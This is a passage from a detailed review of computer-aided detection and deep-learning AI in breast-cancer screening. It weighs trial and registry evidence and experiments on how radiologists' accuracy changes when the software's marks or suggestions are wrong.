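Matthew Gromet, who headed breast imaging at a large practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, reached a more favourable conclusion in 2008. His practice had two radiologists read each mammogram until 2003, when it switched to one radiologist with CAD. He compared 112,413 examinations under the old system with 118,808 under the new one, all read by the same nine radiologists. Yee reports that sensitivity was 81.4% for the first of the two readers, 88% for the pair and 90.4% for a single reader with CAD. The recall rate was 10.2% for the first reader, 11.9% for the pair and 10.6% with CAD. Compared with double reading, the single reader with CAD had a statistically significant reduction in recall rate, but the increase in sensitivity was not significant.

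These radiologists read about 9,500 mammograms a year and had averaged over 13,000 readings with CAD, so inexperience could not have limited their performance. But the rise in sensitivity overstates the gain in cancers found. A reader with CAD found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 women, only 2% more than the 4.12 found by the first reader in a pair. Sensitivity rose by nine points mainly because known missed cancers fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. CAD may have caused that fall, but fewer cancers among the women in the later years, or less complete follow-up, would have had the same effect. The first reader is also an imperfect stand-in for someone who works alone, because the first reader knows a colleague will look next.

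Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist then at the University of Chicago, thought that studies comparing one period with another were using the wrong measure. AuntMinnie (2011) reports a hypothetical example he gave at a conference. In it, 100 new cancers appear each year, and radiologists miss 20 but find them all at the next annual screen. CAD then halves the number they miss.

| | Before CAD | First year with CAD | Second year with CAD |
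|---|---|---|---|
| New cancers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Left over from the year before | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Found | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Missed until the next screen | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The number of cancers found rises for one year and then returns to 100, although CAD still halves the number missed every year. The benefit is that radiologists find ten cancers a year earlier. A before-and-after study that counts only detections would show no effect, so Nishikawa wanted such studies to measure the size and stage of the cancers instead.

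His argument also affects the registry studies that measured sensitivity. They counted a cancer as missed only if it was found within a year and, in the 2015 study, before the next screen. In his example, every missed cancer is found only at the next screen, so the records would show no misses in any year. Real cancers grow at different rates and some would be found between screens, but the registry data would still leave out part of any benefit. His argument cannot explain the evidence of harm, such as the extra recalls in Fenton's studies or the lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists.

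Nishikawa preferred sequential studies like Freer and Ulissey's. He calculated that in seven large ones, CAD raised sensitivity by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%, while studies that compared periods with and without CAD found an average gain of under 2% in cancers detected. He dismissed two meta-analyses because they had pooled the two designs. He acknowledged that radiologists in sequential studies might look only briefly at the mammogram before seeing the CAD marks, or might try harder than usual to avoid being outdone by the software. The published studies did not show which happened. He also pointed out that radiologists probably miss fewer than one cancer per 1,000 women, so a study needs a very large number of women to show that CAD helps find some of the missed cancers. Fenton's team had estimated that measuring an effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms.

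A randomised trial in England avoided many of these problems. Unlike the British trial of 180 selected cases described earlier, it studied women attending routine screening. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Gilbert and colleagues assigned 31,057 women to double reading, to one reader with CAD, or to both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Among the women whose mammograms were read both ways, double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and had a recall rate of 3.4%, while one reader with CAD found 198 and had a recall rate of 3.9%. According to NEJM Clinician (2008), this group contained 28,204 women, so reading with CAD led to about 140 more recalls.

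The trial had no comparison group in which one reader worked without CAD, so it cannot show directly how much the software helped. Indirect evidence suggests that it did help. In the study of 99,013 screens mentioned earlier, the first reader found 616 (88%) of the 698 cancers that the two readers found between them. If the same proportion held in England, one reader alone would have found about 176 cancers, 22 fewer than the reader with CAD found.

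However, the two methods did not find all the same cancers. Since at least one method found each of the 227 cancers, both must have found 170, double reading alone 29, and the reader with CAD alone 28. A programme that switched from two readers to one with CAD would have found almost as many cancers but missed them in different women. Some of this difference is ordinary variation, because two pairs of human readers would also disagree. The 227 also exclude any cancer that both methods missed, so the trial's reported sensitivity of about 87% for each method is too high.

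According to Yee (2008), the trial's investigators thought that CAD could raise detection to the level of double reading where single reading was standard. Single reading was standard in the United States, but the registries there showed no such rise. The English readers may have used the software more carefully because they were in a trial. The trial design may also have kept them alert. Nishikawa notes that they got no CAD output for a small share of cases and knew they might have to read a case without it.

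### Deep-learning detectors enter screening

The newer detectors have produced better results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI gave each examination in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10 and could highlight suspicious findings on the images. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. Earlier reports from the trial showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

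Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test because they surface after a negative screen. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for those screened without it. The researchers aimed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it, and they narrowly succeeded. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although news reports announced a 12% reduction.

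Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 and 93 in the control group. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues counted fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) with AI, but did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

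Germany took a different approach in the PRAIM study, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" in the case list. A "safety net" covered the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist called one of these examinations unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert, outlined the area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

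The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, including 260,739 in the AI group. After adjustment, radiologists in that group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 compared with 38.3. More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, which was found in 1.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group. The rates for invasive cancer were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that chance could explain. CAD had also shifted detection towards DCIS, whereas in MASAI the gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancer.

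PRAIM was not randomised, and its results depend heavily on how they are adjusted. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this while still collecting data and changed their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag. Before this weighting, the AI group had a higher recall rate than the control group (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4), and afterwards its rate was slightly lower. Several other adjustment methods gave similar results, and a check with a fake intervention correctly showed almost no effect.

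In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which Eisemann and colleagues cite, AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of AI in Hungary as an additional reader after ordinary double reading, to send cases back for another review. It reports that this could detect 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. Both radiologists finish before the AI's result comes in, so it cannot lead them to drop a finding, although they may still be less careful if they know that it will check their work.

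### Why the newer results are better

The most obvious difference from CAD is that the detectors are more accurate and interrupt less. The 2015 registry study estimated that, even on optimistic assumptions about CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one cancer that would otherwise be missed. PRAIM's safety net showed 2,233 alerts, and 204 of them, about one in eleven, led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists had good reason to take these alerts seriously, but they rejected more than half of them, and Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

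CAD and the AI in MASAI also do different jobs. CAD marked nearly every case and did not change the number of readers. In MASAI, the AI's output determines how many radiologists read each mammogram, so some of the benefit may come from assigning two radiologists to the cases where they are most useful, which does not require any radiologist to read better with AI than without it.

In 59% of the examinations in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two radiologists had used the AI viewer, and the software did not show its results to the other. If the AI led one radiologist to overlook a cancer, the colleague could still catch it. American radiologists with CAD usually had no such colleague. The favourable German result comes from pairs of readers, so it may not carry over to a clinic where one person reads alone with the same software.

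Comparing sensitivities from different studies can't establish how much the technology has improved. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's detector on 115,973 British mammograms, in which the first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% and the AI 54.1%. Both figures are lower than the 85% from the American registries, mostly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months instead of 12 and so counted many more later cancers as missed.

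### Cancers that the AI misses

A programme can find more cancers overall while its radiologists become worse at finding those the AI misses. In MASAI, sensitivity rose by between six and seven percentage points. If the AI rated 15 of every 100 cancers as low risk, for example, radiologists could have found four of those instead of nine, and sensitivity would still have risen by six points if they found 11 more of the other 85.

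Complete reliance on the AI's "normal" tag, the most extreme automation bias possible, would hardly have reduced the gain in cancer detection that PRAIM reported. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among them would have gone undetected, but the adjusted gain in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The group's recalls would have dropped by about 13%, from 37.4 to 32.6 per 1,000 women.

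The paper also gives raw counts for these examinations in both groups, which come closer to a direct test:

| Examinations that the AI tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

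Radiologists who could see the tag found cancer in these examinations little more than half as often as those who could not. This is consistent with omission errors, but the table includes only 45 cancers, and chance alone could just about produce a difference this large. The counts are also unadjusted, and radiologists chose which examinations to read in which viewer. If they switched to the other viewer when something looked odd, the control group would have had more cancers to find.

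Radiologists do not seem to have simply accepted whatever the AI called normal. If they had, they would have recalled fewer of these women, but they recalled slightly more. They did read these examinations faster, in 39 seconds on average compared with 67 seconds for the rest. That may be sensible, since cancer was very rare among them. The study has no reading times for the control group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the tags "may exploit automation bias" in a useful way, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The same influence could make them less likely to recall a woman whose cancer the AI had missed. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many interval cancers arose in each group, and how many of those the AI had tagged as normal.

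MASAI may provide a cleaner comparison because women were randomly assigned to its groups. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that her team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms so that they can compare how radiologists did on low-risk examinations with and without its help. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening. However, one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram in the AI group, while two did in the control group. If radiologists with AI missed more cancers on these mammograms, either automation bias or the loss of the second reader could explain it.

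The share of cancers that the AI misses can also change after a clinic installs it. Google's researchers ran their detector at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset the threshold because the scores differed from those in the earlier test. A radiologist who has learned to trust unmarked images could not easily notice such a change.

England began a much larger trial in November 2026. It is to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Besides the overall detection rate, its researchers could report how often radiologists in each group found the cancers that the AI had rated as low risk. Such cases are rare, but the trial should include enough of them to compare the groups.

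## Experiments that show mammogram readers wrong computer advice

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that screening programmes learn of missed cancers only later, if at all. Experimenters avoid this problem by using old mammograms with a known outcome. They also know what the software marked on each one, so they can separate the cancers it found from those it missed, which the registry studies of CAD could not do.

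### Two groups of readers, one set of cases

Alberdi and colleagues (2004) began the first of these experiments to estimate a number for the reliability model described earlier: how often readers miss a cancer that the software has also missed. The British trial contained only about 16 such cancers, so they built the 60-case follow-up set from the manufacturer's archive. They did not want readers to notice how badly the software was doing, so they included about as many correctly marked cancers as the trial's sets had and added the failures to those.

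The CAD software marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly. It missed the other 20, marking only the wrong places in 11 cases and nothing on the images in 9.

Twenty readers from the trial read the set with CAD and recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% for readers with CAD in the trial. To test whether the software had misled them or the cases were unusually hard, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to read the same films without CAD. These readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

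| Share of correct decisions | 20 readers with CAD | 19 other readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The readers without CAD saw no marks. The rows sort their decisions by what the software would have shown them.

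The gap is widest, at 25 percentage points, for cancers without any marks. But the readers with CAD also did 9 points worse on the cancers that the software had marked correctly, where it should have helped. That difference could be chance, or the two groups could have differed in some way unrelated to the software.

The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. This should have favoured the CAD group, since the trial treated radiologists as its most highly qualified readers. But the readers without CAD recalled more healthy women, and being more willing to recall would have raised their sensitivity on every kind of cancer. If the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers reflects such a difference between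 the groups, subtracting it from the other gaps leaves 4 points for the wrongly marked cancers and 16 for the unmarked ones. This correction is crude, but it suggests that the evidence for automation bias here comes mainly from the nine unmarked cancers.

A stricter recall threshold does little to excuse the results for those nine. Among the women whose images had no marks, readers without CAD recalled 46% of those with cancer and 12% of the healthy ones. Cancelling half of these recalls at random would have reduced the figures to 23% and 6%. The readers with CAD recalled 21% and 6%, so they recalled fewer healthy women but were no better than chance at choosing which recalls to drop. A reader who sensibly becomes stricter drops the least suspicious cases first, and so loses a smaller share of the recalls for cancer than of the recalls for healthy women.

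Some of the cancers may have been invisible on the films. The researchers asked six of the most experienced readers from the second group to look at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. For five of the cancers, at least two of these readers could see nothing even with a magnifying glass. The researchers eventually classed six cancers as probably invisible, four unmarked and two wrongly marked, and repeated the analysis without them. Only five unmarked cancers remained. Sensitivity on those was 33% with CAD and 54% without it, so the gap narrowed only from 25 points to 21.

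The published percentages imply that readers without CAD recalled the women with the four excluded unmarked cancers about 36% of the time, three times as often as healthy women with unmarked images. Readers with CAD recalled the women with these cancers about 6% of the time. Something on the films evidently looked suspicious to readers without CAD, either a trace of the cancer or a harmless area elsewhere.

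### The same readers twice

In the British trial, all 50 readers read every case both with and without CAD, in random order, so the comparison didn't depend on matching separate groups of readers. The trial found no average effect. Alberdi and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that readers changed their decision on about 28% of cases between the two readings. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency. But when readers were unsure about a healthy woman in the reading without CAD, they tended to be closer to "no recall" in the reading with it. There was no such systematic shift for women with cancer. The researchers suspected that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance.

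The readers had also used a diagram to show each area that worried them. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) used 2,889 of these reports to study individual areas of the breast rather than each woman as a whole. It focused on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert had outlined 82 cancerous areas on these films, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them.

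| | Change in how often readers noted the area with CAD | Change in how often they called it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous area, correctly marked | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Cancerous area, unmarked or given the wrong type of mark | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| Harmless area, marked | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |

With CAD, the average reader noted about 0.8 more of the 48 correctly marked areas and 1.6 fewer of the other 34. These changes partly cancelled out, so the total changed by less than one area in 82, too little to detect. Someone looking only at the total might have concluded that readers ignored CAD.

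In about 13.5% of the correct recalls in the reports, the reader had recalled a woman with cancer because of a harmless area and had not picked out the cancer. This happened equally often with and without CAD, 196 times each. It may explain how readers could "find" cancers that expert judges could not see. Such a recall may still lead to a diagnosis, since the woman comes back for more tests, but the doctors start by looking in the wrong place. Alberdi and colleagues warn that the percentage depends on how one decides that a reader has identified the cancer.

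These effects are much smaller than the 25-point gap in the 2004 experiment, but they are better evidence of cause because each reader is compared with themselves. The two figures measure different things, since one cancer can show up as several areas on different views. Still, the comparison suggests that differences between the two groups, or the unusual cases, enlarged the 2004 result.

### Good readers and hard cancers

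The averages might also hide differences between readers. Povyakalo and colleagues looked for these with two measures, both taken from the readings without CAD. A cancer's difficulty is the share of readers who missed it, so a cancer that 10 of the 50 readers missed has a difficulty of 0.2. A reader's discriminating ability is

sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls 80% of women with cancer and 20% of healthy women scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who recalls everyone or recalls women at random scores 0. The 50 readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

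The researchers then fitted two statistical models, one for readings with CAD and one for those without. Each model estimated the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a woman whose cancer had a given difficulty. The researchers subtracted one estimate from the other to map where CAD seemed to help or hurt. They used this map to choose cutoffs of 0.65 for ability and 0.5 for difficulty, then returned to the raw decisions.

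This produced the two results mentioned earlier. For the 44 readers below the line, sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct recalls out of nearly 2,000 decisions, less than one per reader. For the 6 readers above the line, sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct recalls out of 90 decisions, roughly two per reader.

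The analysis was exploratory, and choosing the dividing lines from the same data tends to make a pattern look stronger than it is. The two lines create four combinations of readers and cancers, and the analysis highlights the two with a significant change. The trial's investigators had found no evidence that CAD affected more and less able readers differently.

Regression to the mean could also explain part of the six best readers' later drop. The researchers picked them by their results without CAD, and readers who score highest on one occasion have usually had some luck as well as skill, so they tend to score lower the next time with or without a computer. The researchers considered this explanation unlikely because discriminating ability and unaided sensitivity were not significantly correlated. But the p-value was 0.08, and a sample of 50 readers could easily fail to confirm a modest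 correlation.

The 2008 analysis largely avoids this bias because it rated readers on their combined results with and without CAD. It still found that the best 10 to 20% of readers did worse with CAD on moderately difficult cancerous areas, even though the software had marked those areas correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks may mainly distract such readers, or that these readers had seen so many false marks that they became less suspicious of a doubtful area once the software marked it. So if CAD did harm the best readers, missing marks were not necessarily the cause. Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect when they looked separately at the cancers the software had marked correctly and those it had not.

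### A suggested category instead of a mark

Software can suggest a conclusion as well as mark where to look, and readers seem to follow wrong conclusions much more often than wrong marks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

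| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the computer's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists correctly categorized between five and six of the 12 mammograms, compared with two or three for the others. The most experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). This group included only five radiologists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

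The inexperienced radiologists' fall from 80% to 20% probably reflects both the harm done by wrong suggestions and the loss of help from correct ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how the radiologists would have done alone. If they would have been right 60% of the time, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 percentage points and correct ones raised it by 20. The scoring was also strict because it required the exact BI-RADS category. A radiologist who chose 4 when the correct answer was 5 was counted as wrong, although both categories lead to a biopsy.

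The fake system was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Combining the two columns of the table gives an overall accuracy of 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced ones. The inexperienced group would therefore have scored higher by copying every suggestion. They followed wrong suggestions too often but also rejected some right ones.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) report a similar pattern from a larger online experiment. Ninety-two radiologists each rated both breasts in 15 mammograms, making 2,760 decisions in total. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong, four too high and four too low. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

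In this experiment, the radiologists had to click to see the suggestion, and in about one case in six they did not. They were right in 61% of those cases. This is a rough estimate of their unaided accuracy, and it suggests that wrong suggestions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it. But the radiologists tended to skip the suggestion on mammograms that were clearly normal or clearly abnormal, so their unaided accuracy on the rest may have been lower than 61%.

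The radiologists followed suggestions that were too low more often (73%) than suggestions that were too high (58%). This would fit with their being more easily misled by false reassurance, but a single breast could account for most of the difference, because they largely ignored one of the four suggestions that were too high. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. On those mammograms, the average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

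More than half of the radiologists in the online experiment read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used CAD or AI. British screening readers, who each read at least 5,000 a year, might be harder to mislead.

### Where readers look

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with marks from Lunit's deep-learning detector. The researchers used the detector's real output but chose the cases so that it was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

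On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, the 32-point drop used in the earlier break-even calculation. A typical reader went from finding ten of these cancers to five or six. The same people read the same films both times, so unequal groups cannot explain the drop.

For the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had falsely marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Readers wrongly recalled about 11 of these women without AI, so they too misread most of the images that the AI had misread. With the AI's marks, they recalled eight or nine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example, a normal mammogram on which the AI had put three marks, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI,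 but only two did so with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them, since a reader who finds an area worrying and then sees "35%" beside it may conclude that it is probably harmless.

Both changes amount to fewer recalls, and all ten readers worked without AI first. If they had become stricter by the second round for some other reason, such as having seen the set before, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen even without the AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' visual search changed only where the AI was wrong, which is evidence against a general change between rounds. But readers can look at an image in the same way and still require stronger evidence before recalling the woman. Having half the readers start with AI would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the order.

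The eye tracking was meant to show whether readers miss these cancers because they search less or because they judge differently. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On healthy women's mammograms with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane says in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data explained the mechanism.

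That seems too strong. Over a 30-second reading, the difference is about one fixation fewer. A change that small seems unlikely, by itself, to make a reader miss a third of these cancers, unless the lost fixation was usually the one that would have landed on the cancer. A count of fixations across the whole image cannot show that. The numbers are also consistent with readers having seen the abnormality and dismissed it because it had no mark.

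### When the AI is usually right

An experiment with a more typical mix of AI results had a very different outcome. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 screening radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without a deep-learning detector. The researchers did not select cases because the detector had made mistakes on them.

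| | Without AI | With AI | Could chance explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | No |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | Just about |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | Yes |
| Share of the breast looked at directly | 11.1% | 9.5% | No |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | No |
| Time until first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | Yes |

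With AI, the radiologists ranked cases more accurately, as measured by AUC, and recalled 50 more of the women with cancer over 900 readings. This net gain already accounts for any cancers they missed because the AI had missed them. The gain in sensitivity was of borderline statistical significance, while the gain in AUC was clear.

The eye movements suggest that the AI mostly helped the radiologists judge something they would have looked at anyway. They did not get to the cancer any sooner with AI, but they looked at it for a second longer. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) quotes Gommers as saying that high scores prompted a second, more careful look, while low scores probably reassured the radiologists and let them move on.

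They also looked directly at about one-seventh less of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is when the cancer is in the area the AI has marked, but it could hurt detection when the cancer is elsewhere. An earlier laboratory study, described in AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, found this trade-off when people searched for one letter among others with help from simulated CAD. They spent more time on marked areas and less on the rest, and the benefit for marked targets roughly equalled the loss on unmarked ones.

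The two mammography experiments are compatible because they tested readers under different conditions. Taib and colleagues chose cases in which the AI had missed 35% of the cancers, and measured the harm on those missed cancers. Gommers and colleagues measured the overall result with an AI that made far fewer mistakes. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe noted that the AI alone had outperformed the radiologists who used it, and that they could apparently have trusted it more. Readers misjudged how far to trust the AI in both experiments, rejecting too much good advice in Gommers's and apparently accepting too much bad advice in Taib's.

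### What enriched test sets exaggerate

All of these experiments used enriched test sets, which most obviously distort how often readers face a computer error. By the earlier estimate, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see two or three cancers that the software had missed, whereas Taib and colleagues' readers saw 14 such cancers among 60 cases. Even if their 32-point drop applied in full to routine work, each reader would miss less than one extra cancer a year on average. That loss would have to be weighed against any cancers the AI helped the same reader find among the other 22 or so. In a programme with double reading, the second reader might also catch some of the misses.

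The cases in these experiments may also be unusual. A cancer that good software misses is likely to be faint, and readers are least certain about faint findings. To get enough of these cases, researchers may end up including cancers that almost nobody would find. Alberdi and colleagues had to deal with six that were probably invisible. Any hint from the computer can easily change a reader's guesses on such films, so a large change in recalls does not always mean an equally large loss of cancers that the reader had recognised rather than guessed.

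Readers may also behave differently in a test, because carelessness harms no patient and the high share of cancers changes what they expect to see. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study that found only a low correlation between mammogram readers' accuracy in a test and in the clinic. They point out that the high share of cancers cannot explain the gap between their own two groups, since both read the same set of mammograms. This makes the comparison fair, but the gap may not be as wide at ordinary prevalence.

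### What they may understate

Rarity itself makes people miss things, as the experiment with rare targets described earlier found. Cancers made up a third of the cases in the British trial and two-thirds of those in Taib and colleagues' study. In North American screening the figure is about 0.4%, according to Wolfe in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a screening service's normal workload over several months. The readers missed more of them than readers did when cancers were common.

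Kunar and colleagues also cite a study in which changing the prevalence of chest abnormalities barely affected radiologists' performance, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). In laboratory searches, rare targets mainly make people less willing to say that a target is there, without making them worse at telling targets from everything else. That lowers sensitivity but can leave the AUC unchanged, so the study is compatible with people missing more targets when targets are rare.

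Automation bias could add to this effect. Kunar and colleagues tested the combination on volunteers without medical training, who searched real mammogram images for an added cancer that appeared only rarely. The volunteers missed fewer cancers than before when simulated CAD marked the cancer, but they missed a large proportion when it marked the wrong place. Radiologists search differently from these volunteers, but an experienced reader in a busy clinic has even more reason to expect an unmarked mammogram to be normal.

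Trust may also build up over longer periods than an experiment lasts. Hall reports that the readers in Taib and colleagues' study had little experience of working with AI. A radiologist who has used a detector for two years and has almost never caught it missing a cancer may rely on it more. In a test set with many errors, readers can notice that something is wrong and become more careful. Some readers in the 2004 experiment apparently failed to notice, but all of them had encountered the software before and knew it as a sensitive tool. In an editorial on the 2026 study, the radiologist Paola Clauser raised a similar concern, that in clinics a software update to the AI or the mammography machine could change the error rate without even experienced radiologists realising.

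Better software could make the problem worse for the cancers it misses. The CAD in the British trial failed to mark about a quarter of the cancers correctly and put false marks on the mammograms of most healthy women. When it left a cancerous area unmarked, readers became about 4 or 5 percentage points less likely to pick out that area. In a newer study with a modern detector, the drop was 32 points. Differences in study design, including the order of the rounds in the newer study, could account for much of this gap. But readers would have good reason to give more weight to the absence of a mark when the program is more accurate, so they would be more likely to miss a cancer on the rare occasions when the program misses it.

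Readers may therefore react to a particular error more or less strongly in practice than they do with enriched sets. Researchers could measure the difference by inserting mammograms of cancers that the AI is known to miss into a clinic's normal workload, with safeguards for the real patients, but collecting enough readings would take many months.

### Why false marks do less damage than missing marks

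In the experiments with marks, readers were much better at resisting false marks than at overcoming missing ones, which apparently added to their errors. In the 2004 experiment, readers with CAD were slightly more accurate than the others on healthy women with false marks, and in the 2026 experiment they became more accurate. Hall takes this to mean that radiologists' scepticism towards marks is fairly well judged. That interpretation is generous, because they still recalled about six in ten of these healthy women, although the false marks did not add to their errors.

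One reason is that a mark is easy to check, because the reader can look at the small area it points to and decide. To check an unmarked mammogram, the reader has to search all four images again, which the software seemed to have done already.

In the British trial's area-by-area results, false marks made readers note a harmless area 12 points more often but call it suspicious only 5 points more often. Many readers considered the area and dismissed it, which removed more than half of the effect. Readers can't correct for a missing mark in this way, because they can't judge a cancer they never noted. They noted unmarked cancerous areas 4.7 points less often, and 3.7 points of that loss remained in the final ratings.

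The difference largely disappears when the computer suggests a conclusion. Radiologists, especially the least experienced, often followed BI-RADS suggestions that were too high. A category applies to the whole breast, so there may be no single spot that the reader can inspect and dismiss. A suggestion that is too low also labels the finding harmless, which a missing CAD mark does not do. Draft reports from VLMs resemble these suggestions more than they resemble CAD marks, so radiologists may find a false finding in a draft harder to reject than a false mark.

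Rejecting a false mark also takes skill. In three of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, untrained volunteers looked for a range of masses instead of one particular cancer. When CAD marked the wrong place, they missed more masses and reported more that were not there. They could look at the marked spot, but unlike radiologists, they had not learned what a harmless spot looks like.

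## The errors vision-language models make on medical images

A VLM can describe a diseased lung as normal, report a disease that isn't there, put a real one in the wrong place, or compare the image with an earlier scan it never received. Tests of the models without a human reader give an idea of which errors users will encounter and how often.

### How a model gets from an image to a sentence

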